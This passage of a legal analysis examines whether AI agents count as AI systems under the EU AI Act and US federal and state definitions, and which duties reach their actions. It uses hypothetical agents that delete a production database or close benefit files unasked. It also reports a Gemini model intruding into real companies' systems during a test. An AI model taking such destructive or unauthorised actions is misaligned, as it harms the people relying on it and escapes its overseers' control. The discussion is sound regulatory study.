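The Service Desk reasons from an agent's components rather than from the seven elements. It says that an agent typically contains at least a general-purpose AI model, and is an AI system because it "will usually have some form of interface", which counts as a component of a system. This relies on recital 97 of the Act, which explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. The Service Desk therefore explains why an agent is a system and not just a model, but it doesn't address whether an agent's actions are outputs.

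It comes close, though. The answer says agents can "execute actions" that may affect their environment, and its example is "issuing function calls", another name for tool calls. A function call is generated text, which the Act clearly treats as an output, and here the Commission also treats it as an action.

The Commission explains that it is difficult to be more precise than "typically" and "usually" because the law doesn't define "AI agent" and people use the term for different kinds of product. The doubt is about what the speaker means by "agent", so once someone has described a particular product, Article 3(1) applies to it in the ordinary way.

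The Commission's answer closes with a broader reservation that, because agents are recent and developing fast, its "regulatory considerations are only preliminary at this stage". It adds that its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, may develop further strategies if needed. The same answer tells providers which rules apply to agents, so the reservation probably isn't a warning that agents might turn out not to be AI systems. Still, a company that relied on the answer would be relying on a web page that the Commission itself calls preliminary. Nannini and colleagues complained in April 2026 that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, autonomous tool use or changes in behaviour while a system runs.

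### Agents without a screen, and agents in groups

If an interface makes a model into a system, it may be unclear whether an agent that runs in the background counts as one. The maintenance agent, for example, might start on a timer at 3 a.m. every night, with no engineer ever typing to it. It would have no chat window and might not send a message when it finishes.

The agent is still covered, because none of the seven elements is an interface. Even by the Service Desk's reasoning, a user interface is only an example of the extra components that turn a model into a system, and the runtime and the tools are others. "Some form of interface" may also be broad enough to include a connection between two programs, which every tool-using agent has.

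The Act's rules on general-purpose models bind the company that provides the model. If an agent without a chat window counted as only a model, the firm that built the agent from that model, chose its tools and gave it permission to delete files would have no duties as the provider of an AI system. It would be strange for a missing chat window to have that effect, so the Service Desk's answer is better read as describing the common case.

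Several agents that work together raise a different problem, because Article 3(1) has no rule for counting systems. Suppose the employer splits the hiring agent into one agent that ranks applicants, one that writes to them and one that books interviews. Each is an AI system because it infers outputs from its input. The three together are also a machine-based system that infers outputs from its input, so they also count as a single AI system. Both descriptions can be true, since under recital 12 an AI system may stand alone or be a component of a product.

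Counting the agents as one AI system or several doesn't affect whether the definition is met, since there is at least one AI system either way. It does affect classification, because the booking agent looks harmless if it is judged alone. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would extend that category to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The guidelines are a draft and cover only one category of system, so they can't settle what a system is, but they suggest that the Commission won't let a provider avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts.

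It is harder to decide whether agents that belong to different companies count as one system. A retailer's purchasing agent might negotiate with a supplier's sales agent and agree on a price that neither firm expected. The definition requires a system to be "designed to operate" with some autonomy, and nobody designed these two agents to operate as one system. It seems more natural to count them as two, even though the price came from both.

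### What the critics object to

Many people think the AI Act deals badly with agents, but few of their objections concern the definition in Article 3(1). Nannini and colleagues summarise legal scholarship that finds strain in the Act's assumptions of "discrete technical artifacts, static risk profiles, fixed actor roles". Risk profiles and roles matter in the later tests, which determine who has which duty. Nannini and colleagues also cite The Future Society, a policy organisation, which expects the technical standards for the Act to fall short on agents. This objection also concerns what the Act requires, and it presupposes that the Act applies.

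The definition does assume that AI systems are discrete artefacts. To check whether a system meets the seven elements, a lawyer has to know where it begins and ends. That is easy for a program that scores loans, but an agent's boundary moves if it connects to a new tool or hands part of the work to another agent halfway through a task. A lawyer can still use the definition to establish that an AI system is present. The definition is much less helpful for deciding what belongs to that system, and therefore whose product caused a given change. *Mind the Gap* goes further and proposes a separate definition for agentic systems.

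Recent incidents have also raised doubts about whether the Act applies to agents before they are released. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that a Google Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and that experts disagree on whether the Act's enforcement powers reach models still in testing. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around "placing on the market" and "putting into service". An agent in a laboratory could meet all seven elements of the definition and still be beyond the regulator's reach because nobody has released it, and adding "actions" to Article 3(1) wouldn't change that.

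Regulators also have a practical reason to read the definition broadly enough to include agents. The European Commission says the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements under the Act, so classifying an agent as an AI system has little effect by itself. But if regulators excluded agents from the definition, they could not apply any of the Act's duties for AI systems to them.

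*AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the EU amended the Act that year. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 already use the amendment's later dates for high-risk systems and quote Article 3(1) in its original words.

### What the Court of Justice has been asked

None of the European Commission's documents binds a court. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. National courts can refer questions to the Court of Justice, and the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria has already done so.

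The reference in *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), made in November 2024, arose from a dispute between a mobile phone operator and a customer over automatically generated bills. The notice lists seventeen questions. Those on the AI Act mostly concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The several mentions of "Article 3(1)" all refer to a consumer protection directive, not the AI Act. The Court of Justice could therefore answer these questions without defining an AI system.

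The same court sent a second reference in the same dispute in July 2025. The Court of Justice rejected it that December as manifestly inadmissible because it didn't include enough information, according to *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

A third Bulgarian reference might come closer. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, a commentary that lists the case as pending, describes a dispute between two insurers in which an expert witness used software to prepare a report. The Sofia court asks whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" is a high-risk AI system. Because a high-risk AI system must be an AI system, the Court of Justice could interpret the definition in Article 3(1), though the Sofia court doesn't ask it to. If it did, it would probably address the border between calculation and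 inference, because the expert's software did actuarial arithmetic, and it might not discuss the meaning of "outputs".

The Court therefore appears not to have interpreted Article 3(1) yet, and the best clue to how it would read "decisions" comes from data protection law. In the *SCHUFA* case, which EU Law Radar discusses, a credit agency produced only a probability score and a bank decided whether to lend. The Court held that producing the score was itself automated decision-making if the bank "draws strongly" on it. That ruling concerned a different law and placed the decision at an earlier step, whereas a case about an agent would require the Court to consider the later effect. But the Court refused to let a formal division of labour settle the matter, and a company that blamed its runtime for a deleted database would be relying on such a division.

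## Which EU AI Act duties reach what an agent does?

Most agents are AI systems under the AI Act, but the Act places no requirements on most AI systems. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk systems, this holds even in the eight areas on the Act's high-risk list, because only certain uses in each area count as high-risk. An agent's owner will therefore find it harder to determine which duties apply, if any, than whether the agent is an AI system.

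None of the main triggers is worded around actions as such.

| Provision | Trigger | Worded around |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6 and Annex III | The provider intends the system for a listed use, or as part of certain regulated products | Purpose |
| Article 50(1) | The system interacts directly with people | Interaction |
| Article 50(2) | The system generates synthetic images, audio, video or text | Content |
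| Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | The system manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, with significant harm likely | Technique and effect |
| Article 51 | The general-purpose model inside the system has high-impact capabilities | Capability |
| Article 2(1)(c) | A company outside the EU runs or supplies the system, and its output is used in the EU | Place of use |

Article 4 applies to everyone who supplies or professionally uses an AI system, without any further trigger. It requires them to support their staff's understanding of AI. The retailer with the maintenance agent has this duty, but it doesn't govern whether the agent may delete files.

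### High-risk uses

For most agents, high-risk status depends on "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is the company or authority that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. An employer that builds and uses its own hiring agent is both provider and deployer.

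The test therefore depends on documents that exist before the agent does anything. The European Commission's draft requires providers to classify a system before they sell it or put it into service, so a system can be high-risk before it has ever run. Human involvement makes almost no difference to the classification, so a hiring agent is in the same category whether a manager approves every rejection or the agent sends them without review.

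The hiring agent is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that performs only a "narrow procedural task" or meets one of three similar conditions, and the Commission's draft applies this exemption to software that only schedules interviews or acknowledges applications. But the employer can't exempt the scheduling part of an agent that also ranks people, because the Commission assesses such linked actions together.

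Another sentence in the draft seems to deny the exemption to any component of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whatever their purpose. This is probably careless drafting, because a nearby paragraph keeps the exemption for functions that are "genuinely separable", and the sentence refers to the wrong paragraph.

High-risk status applies to the system, so the provider's duties cover the rejection emails and calendar bookings whether or not these are outputs. It's less clear that the duties suit an agent. Article 15 requires accuracy, consistency and robustness, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that judging accuracy requires a standard for what counts as a correct output. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. It found suppliers and managed stock competently, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave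 steep discounts to employees who asked. Over a month, it lost money through many poor choices rather than a single erroneous output. The robustness requirement suits agents better, because it covers resilience to errors in the system's environment, including those that arise from contact with people and other systems. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements.

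The benefits agent is probably high-risk too. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, and also systems they use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" those benefits. These verbs describe actions, which is unusual in the Act, and they leave little doubt that the Annex covers an agent that closes files without assessing anyone's claim. According to the European Commission's draft, a system intended solely to revoke benefits is covered even if it had no part in evaluating eligibility.

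The office could reply that it wanted to clear a backlog, not revoke anything, and that finding incomplete files is clerical work. The draft partly supports this, since a system that flags incomplete forms for return to the applicant may be performing a narrow procedural task. But the benefits agent ends payments instead of returning forms, and the exemption covers only systems that don't materially influence the outcome. Under the draft, even a tool that only flags suspicious applications for a human to investigate is high-risk. It isn't entirely clear which benefits count as essential, though sickness, unemployment and housing benefits do and tax remission doesn't.

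The maintenance agent almost certainly isn't high-risk. The nearest entry in Annex III covers safety components in the operation of critical infrastructure, including some digital infrastructure. The 2024 Act defined a safety component as one that has a "safety function" or whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The 2026 amendments tie the safety function to intended purpose. In the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A recital in the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as automation, service efficiency or performance optimisation.

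The European Commission's draft is narrower still. It requires that a safety component directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and that a member state has identified the organisation using it as critical. An online retailer is unlikely to qualify. Even in a critical cloud computing centre, the draft counts a system that controls fire alarms as high-risk, but not one that manages trouble tickets or optimises the network. Freeing disk space is much closer to optimising the network than to controlling fire alarms, and losing a database, however expensive, is not physical damage.

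### Agents without a fixed purpose

Each of these three agents has one job, but many companies sell agents that will attempt almost any office task. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intended purpose fits such agents badly, because their provider can't easily know in advance where customers will use them. The Act also leaves unclear whether a provider can avoid the high-risk category by describing other uses, or whether authorities may consider what customers do with the agent. If describing other uses is enough, agents with serious effects on people could escape the Act's core duties.

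Under its draft, the European Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. The Commission looks at all of the provider's materials, including contracts, usage policies and advertising. For example, terms of service that forbid recruitment don't exclude that use if the sales page shows the agent ranking applicants.

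Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this as "much-needed clarity", but the Commission's reading is hard to reconcile with the Act's text. The Act defines intended purpose by the uses a provider specifies, whereas the Commission treats a use as specified if the provider fails to exclude it. The draft also considers whether a high-risk use is "reasonably foreseeable", although the Act has a separate concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition falls outside the intended purpose. A court might not accept the Commission's reading, but providers would benefit from being vague under a literal one.

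A provider can stay out of the category by excluding high-risk uses clearly and everywhere. If the benefits office buys such an agent and sets it to work on case files, the office changes the intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to help by supplying technical documentation, explaining known failure modes and giving access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that this duty doesn't apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The same exclusion therefore keeps the original provider out of the high-risk category and frees it from helping the office, which may know little about how the agent works.

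Article 25 also assumes that a person or company changes the purpose. An assistant told to deal with a manager's inbox might find job applications there and reject a few of them. If the provider excluded recruitment and the manager never asked for it, it's hard to say who modified the intended purpose. The definition of foreseeable misuse doesn't quite fit either, since it refers to human behaviour and interaction with other systems, not to a task the agent starts without being asked.

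All of this is based on a draft that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, but none appears to have come out by early December.

### Interaction and content

Article 50(1) of the Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), adopted in July, apply this duty to any agent that can interact with the person instructing it, or with others while it makes bookings, handles correspondence or concludes contracts. The agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. A provider who can't tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people must design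 it to identify itself wherever contact is "reasonably likely".

Conventus Law, a legal news site, wrote that the earlier draft of these guidelines went further than the Act, which never uses the word "agent". It also reports that the Commission considered adding agent concepts to the 2026 amendments and chose not to. The criticism has some merit, since Article 50(1) requires that people know they are dealing with AI but doesn't mention the person behind it.

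The guidelines also contain the EU's most direct statement on whether outputs include actions. The European Commission writes that a system that interacts with people should be able to respond with "contextual output (including any type of content or actions)". This wording makes an action a kind of output, which the Commission never quite said in its guidelines on the definition of an AI system. But the passage concerns exchanges that a person can perceive, so it gives weaker support for calling a silent deletion an output.

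The hiring agent interacts with applicants when it arranges interview times, so it has to tell them it is an AI. It is less clear whether this duty covers a rejection sent from a no-reply address, because the Commission requires that a two-way exchange be possible. Booking interviews is therefore the clearest trigger for the disclosure duty, even though that task alone would be exempt from the high-risk rules. Emails that a human has "properly reviewed and sent" don't need the disclosure, but a manager who clicks a button without reading them probably doesn't meet that condition.

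The benefits agent never contacts claimants, so Article 50(1) doesn't entitle them to notice, and they may learn of the closure only when their payments stop. The maintenance agent does interact with the engineers who instruct it, and the Commission lists coding agents among its examples, so its provider must make sure the engineers know it is an AI system, unless that is already obvious to them. This duty doesn't apply if the agent starts on a timer and communicates only with other software, because the Commission excludes backend calls between machines whose outputs aren't meant to reach a person.

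Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic content in a form that machines can detect. This duty could apply to emails the hiring agent writes, but it does not apply to a closed file or a deleted database, because neither is an image, a recording or a text.

### Harmful effects

Two prohibitions in Article 5 refer to effects. One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, and the other covers exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Both require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. The European Commission's Service Desk says these prohibitions are particularly relevant to agents and that providers may have to build in safeguards to comply.

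A sales agent could break these rules by inventing a deadline to frighten a confused pensioner into signing a contract. But the harm has to result from distorting someone's behaviour. However serious the damage, neither prohibition would apply to the benefits agent, which stops payments without persuading anyone, or the maintenance agent, which deletes a database without influencing any customers.

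The 2026 amendments added prohibitions on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. These prohibitions are worded around content. According to the recitals, they apply not only where the provider intended such material, but also where it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. EU lawmakers haven't written a similar trigger for foreseeable deletions, payments or account closures.

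### Outputs used in the Union

The meaning of "output" matters more in practice in Article 2, which sets the Act's territorial reach. A company that sells an agent in the EU is covered wherever it is based. Article 2(1)(c) also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

Suppose a US employer with no business in Europe uses the hiring agent to fill a remote job, and the agent rejects an applicant in Lyon. If the ranking is the only output, the employer used it in the United States and the Act doesn't apply. If the rejection is also an output, it reached someone in France, but it's awkward to say the applicant "used" it, since they only received it. People use a report or a picture, but an action more often helps or harms them. Article 2(1)(c) therefore clearly covers actions only if an output counts as used wherever it takes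 effect.

The European Commission also limits the rule when applying it to transparency duties. Use in the EU that is "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" should not by itself bring in a foreign provider, and a foreign deployer is covered if it foresees that its output will be used there. This works for a video that an advertising agency chooses to publish, but less well for an agent that picks its own websites and servers. If a foreign company's agent broke into a European database on its own initiative, the company could argue that it neither foresaw nor authorised the result, and its argument would be stronger the less control it had kept over the agent.

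### The model underneath

The Act has separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which others can build into many systems. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, or if the Commission designates it. According to the European Commission's Service Desk, a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive for designation. The ability to act can therefore trigger these duties for the model, but not for an agent that someone builds with it.

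Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Code requires providers to consider four risks in every case:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Providers must also test the model in realistic settings, including with tools and over sequences of actions, and restrict or withhold it if they find the risk unacceptable.

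This route covers agents whose purpose is too vague for Annex III, but a systemic risk must significantly affect the EU market or society and be able to spread widely, so one retailer's lost database doesn't qualify. The duties apply to the model's provider, which, as Gardhouse and colleagues observe, can't fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone connects the model to particular tools. These rules don't require the retailer to consider whether its maintenance agent should be able to delete live files.

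Supervision is divided the same way. The 2026 amendments give the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group. The AI Office would therefore generally supervise an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model. If the retailer builds an agent on that model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the agent.

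### From actions to duties

Nannini and colleagues list nine kinds of agent, with the typical actions of each and the laws those actions can trigger. In their view, an agent's legal position depends on its field, the external actions it performs and whose rights those actions affect. Four of the nine kinds illustrate this.

| Kind of agent | Typical actions | Rules it can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Ranks candidates, drafts rejections, books interviews | High-risk duties; data protection law |
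| Customer service | Retrieves order histories, processes refunds | Article 50; data protection law; high-risk duties if part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Finance | Checks invoices, triggers payments | Data protection law; high-risk duties if it assesses creditworthiness |
| Coding and operations | Runs code, deploys software | Article 50; EU cybersecurity law if the code goes into digital products |

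Customer service agents and finance agents both move money, but that does not make either high-risk under the AI Act. An agent that judges a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, even if it never acts on an account. The Act's classification depends mostly on the field an agent is used in and the people it affects. The agent's actions matter more under the other laws on the list, such as data protection law, which has its own rule on automated decisions.

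The taxonomy is still useful for the AI Act because it shows how easily an agent can change category. If the retailer gives its maintenance agent access to the applicant database and asks for a shortlist, the agent becomes a recruitment agent, though its model and runtime haven't changed. Nannini and colleagues wrote before the 2026 amendments and the Commission's latest guidelines, so their list is better as a method than as a guide to current deadlines.

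### When the duties start

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. They postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council say the postponement was needed because technical standards were late and national arrangements were unfinished. The transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026. The new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, which was also the deadline for marking content from generative systems already on the market. The prohibitions on manipulation and exploitation, and the duties for general-purpose models, were already in force.

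For now, an employer whose hiring agent rejects people automatically has to make the agent identify itself to applicants but has none of the Act's high-risk duties. According to the European Commission's draft, those duties apply to systems already in use before August 2026 only if their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that started using its agent before August 2026 could therefore run it until 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless a change such as adding a tool for stopping payments counts as a significant design change.

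## Which US definitions of AI include agents?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act, so whether an agent counts as AI depends on which federal or state text applies. Most of the definitions include agents built around a language model, but they do so in different ways, and some make it easier for a company to argue that the law does not cover what its agent did.

The main federal definition, from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, is section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2024). It lists the things an AI system can make. The current Texas definition, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), refers to outputs. Two others refer to taking actions: a Vermont definition, reproduced in FindLaw's *Vermont Statutes Title 3. Executive, § 5021. Definition*, and an earlier Texas one, reproduced in Public.Law's *Tex. Gov't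 Code Section 2054.621*. The table groups these four definitions and two others by wording and applies each to the maintenance agent, which deleted a retailer's production database while freeing disk space.

| Wording | Text | Status | Would it cover the maintenance agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, with examples | Texas Business and Commerce Code 551.001 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes |
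| Outputs, with no list | California Government Code 11546.45.5 | Enacted in 2024 | Yes |
| Closed list and human-defined objectives | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | In force since 2021 | Yes, despite two phrases that invite objections |
| Named software agents | Section 238(g) of the 2019 defence authorization act | Other federal texts still use it | Yes, almost by name |
| Actions | Vermont title 3, section 5021 | In force in January 2024 | Yes, and probably a simple deletion script too |
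| Actions and learning | Texas Government Code 2054.621 | In force in June 2024 | Yes, if adjusting to results counts as learning |

### Outputs, with and without examples

The Texas act covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate "outputs, including content, decisions, predictions, or recommendations". This is close to the OECD's current wording, apart from the order of the list, and the definition in Illinois's 2024 law on AI in employment, House Bill 3773, is even closer. A tool call is an output under both state laws, so both count an agent as an AI system.

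Arguing that a deletion isn't an output is harder in Texas than in most places. The state's general rules for reading its codes treat "including" as introducing a list that isn't exhaustive, so the absence of "actions" doesn't imply that actions are excluded. The act also tells courts to interpret it broadly in line with its purposes. One purpose is to protect people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" of AI systems, and an agent with permission to delete live files poses a foreseeable risk.

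The retailer's lawyers could reply that the first purpose the Texas Legislature listed is to advance the responsible development and use of AI. They could also raise the same grammatical objection as under the OECD definition, that the lost database is the influence and not the output. The instruction to read the law broadly doesn't remove that objection, but it makes a Texas court more likely to resolve the doubt in favour of coverage.

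Classifying an agent as an AI system under the Texas act does not by itself determine whom the act protects. The act defines a "consumer" as a resident acting in an individual or household context and excludes anyone acting in an employment context. A provision that protects only consumers would not help an applicant whom the hiring agent rejects, but it could help a shopper whose order history was lost with the retailer's database.

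California's 2024 definition covers a system that can infer how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, and it gives no examples of outputs. A court therefore can't reason that a deletion is unlike the listed examples, such as a prediction or a recommendation. But anyone arguing that the deletion is an output also can't rely on the word "decisions", which is their best argument under the OECD text. The case would depend on the ordinary meaning of "output", which could support either side, since a factory's output is what it makes but a program's output is usually what appears on the screen.

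SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, uses the same formula to define an "artificial intelligence model". The statute defines the model as a kind of "system", so the distinction engineers draw between models and systems isn't reliable there, even though the word "model" would seem to leave out the runtime and everything that happens after the tool call.

### The federal definition

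The first sentence of section 9401(3) defines AI as a machine-based system that "can" make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments, in pursuit of "a given set of human-defined objectives". The second describes AI systems as using their inputs to perceive environments, abstract those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and "use model inference to formulate options for information or action".

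The first sentence repeats the OECD's closed list of 2019, so a deletion counts only if it fits one of those three words. The agent qualifies more easily, because the definition depends on what a system "can" make. A system that can delete an old copy of a file can nearly always recommend deleting it, so even a reader who takes all three words to mean information would have to accept that the maintenance agent is AI.

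Unlike the OECD's current text, the federal definition doesn't mention content or the word "generate". Custis, Walker and colleagues argue in a set of expert commentaries on AI definitions that it applies to generative AI anyway, partly because predictive modelling underlies generation. By the same argument, a tool call is a prediction, since a language model produces it by predicting one piece of text after another. That is technically correct, but most readers of the statute probably wouldn't expect "predictions" to include tool calls, and "decisions" is a more natural word for what an agent does.

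**"Human-defined objectives".** The maintenance agent chose which file to delete, so a company could object that an agent that sets its own goals isn't pursuing human-defined ones. The OECD's 2019 text was open to the same objection. Custis and colleagues partly share this worry, and write that the phrase fails to account for agents that are increasingly designed to "define their own intentions". One of their examples is Constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic has used, in which AI models guide another model's development under principles that people wrote. They suggest that such principles are at least a step more abstract than objectives.

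If an objective counts as human-defined only when a person has spelled it out, the definition fits an agent less well the more the agent works out for itself. The most autonomous agents would be the first to fall outside it, which Congress is unlikely to have intended.

The grammar also supports the opposite reading. A system is AI if it "can" make decisions for human-defined objectives, and the sentence doesn't require all of its objectives to come from a human. The engineers gave the maintenance agent its main objective, and its choice of file served that objective, much as a removal firm clearing a house is still working to the owner's objective when it decides which boxes to carry out first.

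An agent that takes its goals only from other agents is a harder case. Usually a person gave the first agent in the chain its goal, and the others could have taken instructions from a person even if they never did. The OECD removed "human-defined" from its definition in 2023, but its stated reason was that objectives can be implicit, not that they can come from other agents. Custis and colleagues would amend the federal text to read "direct or indirect human-defined objectives", which would remove the doubt, although the present words already seem broad enough.

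The phrase **"formulate options for information or action"** gives a company a better argument that the definition excludes its agent. Formulating an option doesn't include choosing it, so the phrase seems to describe software that prepares possible actions for someone else to pick from. For example, a benefits program might suggest three ways to deal with an incomplete file and wait for a caseworker to choose. The benefits agent in the earlier hypothetical does more than the phrase describes, because it closes the file itself. The phrase does include the word "action", but only as something the system formulates options for.

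But an agent still does what the definition describes, even though it also does more, because it has to arrive at a possible action before it can take one. The phrase fits the agent cycle rather well, since a tool call is only a possible action until the runtime carries it out.

The first sentence supports the same reading. Deciding means choosing among options, so the word "decisions" would add little if AI systems only laid out options for others. Those decisions also "influence" environments, and the virtual ones presumably include a retailer's server.

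The narrow reading therefore doesn't exclude agents from the definition. It is stronger as an argument about how much of what an agent does the definition describes. Congress mentioned perceiving, modelling and formulating options, but not carrying them out. Anyone arguing that "AI" in a federal text includes the deletion, and not just the reasoning that led to it, would have to rely on the word "decisions". The amendments that Custis and colleagues propose would add generating new content to the definition's second sentence but keep "formulate options for information or action" as it stands.

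These arguments matter outside the 2020 act because presidents and states have reused its definition. According to Custis and colleagues, Presidents Biden and Trump used it in six executive orders on AI between 2023 and 2025. One of them, a January 2025 order on keeping American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025), defines "artificial intelligence" only by reference to section 9401(3). By November 2025, several states had also adopted definitions in the style of the federal act or the OECD. If a state uses the federal wording to impose duties on private companies, the arguments about objectives and options could decide a dispute. Congress seems not to have amended the definition. The history in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, a page in a legal database, lists only the original act, which became law in January 2021.

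### The federal definition that names software agents

Congress had already written a definition that avoids these problems. Under section 238(g) of the defence authorization act for 2019, a system is AI if it meets any one of five alternatives. The last covers a system designed to act rationally, including "an intelligent software agent" that achieves goals through means such as planning, decision making and acting. This comes close to describing the maintenance agent. Deleting a live database wasn't rational, but the test is what the system was designed to do. Another alternative covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight".

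The newer definition mentions neither agents nor acting. Dropping software agents looks like a side effect of adopting the OECD's template, though a company might treat it as a sign that Congress no longer wanted to cover them. Custis and colleagues write that Congress wanted one definition for defence and civilian agencies in place of several competing ones, and aligned it with the OECD's. They also approve of removing comparisons with humans, such as systems that act like a person.

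Congress didn't repeal the older definition either. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget both refer to it. Custis and colleagues call these references incorrect and the definition outdated. That seems too strong, at least for the statute, because Congress can use an older definition in a later act. So federal officials may have to use the two definitions for different purposes. An agent built on a language model meets both, but this is obvious only under the older one.

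### Definitions built on actions

Vermont's definition covers systems that perceive an environment through data and interpret it "to take an action or actions or to imitate intelligent behavior" for a specific goal. The maintenance agent fits this definition because it lists the files on a server, judges from their names which one is an old copy, and deletes it to free disk space. The deletion is an action, so it doesn't matter whether it is also an output. The definition governs a chapter of Vermont's laws on the executive branch, so a private retailer wouldn't be subject to it, but the benefits agent belongs to a public office and also fits the definition.

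This wording covers too much. The retailer's alternative to an agent, a short deletion script, collects data about the files, compares the data with a size rule and an age rule, and takes an action for a specific goal. The EU AI Act excludes it because the script doesn't infer anything, but Vermont's definition doesn't require inference. A court could exclude the script only by finding that it doesn't really "perceive" or "interpret" anything. If the court read those words more broadly, a thermostat might also count as AI.

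Definitions in other styles have the same weakness. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) analysed one hundred legal and policy definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would treat a cheap calculator as AI, and another third had no definition. A calculator acts only on its own display, so a definition that leaves out actions can still be imprecise.

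The 2023 Texas definition uses almost the same words as Vermont's but also requires the system to be capable of "learning and adapting behavior" by analysing how its earlier actions affected the environment. Learning is optional in Vermont's definition, under which a system "can also" learn, whereas the Texas definition joins the two requirements with "and". The Texas definition therefore excludes the deletion script, which does the same thing every night whatever happened the night before.

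The definition may also exclude some agents. During a run, the maintenance agent sees how much space each deletion has freed and chooses its next step accordingly. This matches the wording about adapting behaviour by analysing the effects of prior actions almost exactly. It is less clear whether the agent is also learning, because the underlying model has not changed when the run ends, and the next run begins from scratch unless the developer has given the agent a stored memory. If a court required a lasting change, many agents would fall outside the definition even though it is written around action.

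The better reading is that adjusting within a run is enough. The definition requires only a capability and describes how the system must learn, and an agent that reads the results of its tool calls learns in that way. But this definition leaves more doubt than the "outputs" wording does, so a definition that mentions actions isn't always safer for covering agents.

The 2023 law also defines an "automated final decision system", which makes final decisions, judgments or conclusions "without human intervention". Texas therefore had separate terms for systems that act and software that decides. The benefits agent could fall under both, because it chooses which files to close and then closes them.

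### How Texas moved from actions to outputs

Texas passed a law that included the word "actions" and, within two years, a much broader law that did not. Four texts show how the wording changed.

| Text | What makes something an AI system |
|---|---|
| Government Code 2054.621 (2023) | It can take actions or imitate intelligent behaviour, and can learn from the effects |
| Draft governance act (2024) | The same |
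| House Bill 1709, as introduced | It uses machine learning for tasks associated with human intelligence or perception |
| House Bill 149, as passed in 2025 | It infers how to generate outputs |

The 2023 law concerned the state government and set up an advisory council on AI. The 2024 draft, state legislator Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, kept the definition but would have imposed duties on businesses that develop, distribute or use "high-risk" AI systems, such as carrying out impact assessments and telling consumers that they are dealing with AI.

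The wording about actions was gone by the time the bill was formally introduced as House Bill 1709, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. That version defined an AI system as "the use of machine learning and related technologies" to let computers perform tasks such as computer vision, language processing and content generation. The maintenance agent would still have been covered because it uses a language model to process file names, regardless of what it then does to the files. House Bill 149 replaced this definition with the current one about outputs.

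The definitions come without explanations, so we can only infer why they changed. The sponsor replaced one template with another, then replaced that one with the wording that much of the world already uses. "Actions" disappeared before "outputs" arrived, so nobody seems to have weighed one word against the other. That weakens an argument a company might make, that legislators saw a definition that included "actions", rejected it and so meant to leave actions out.

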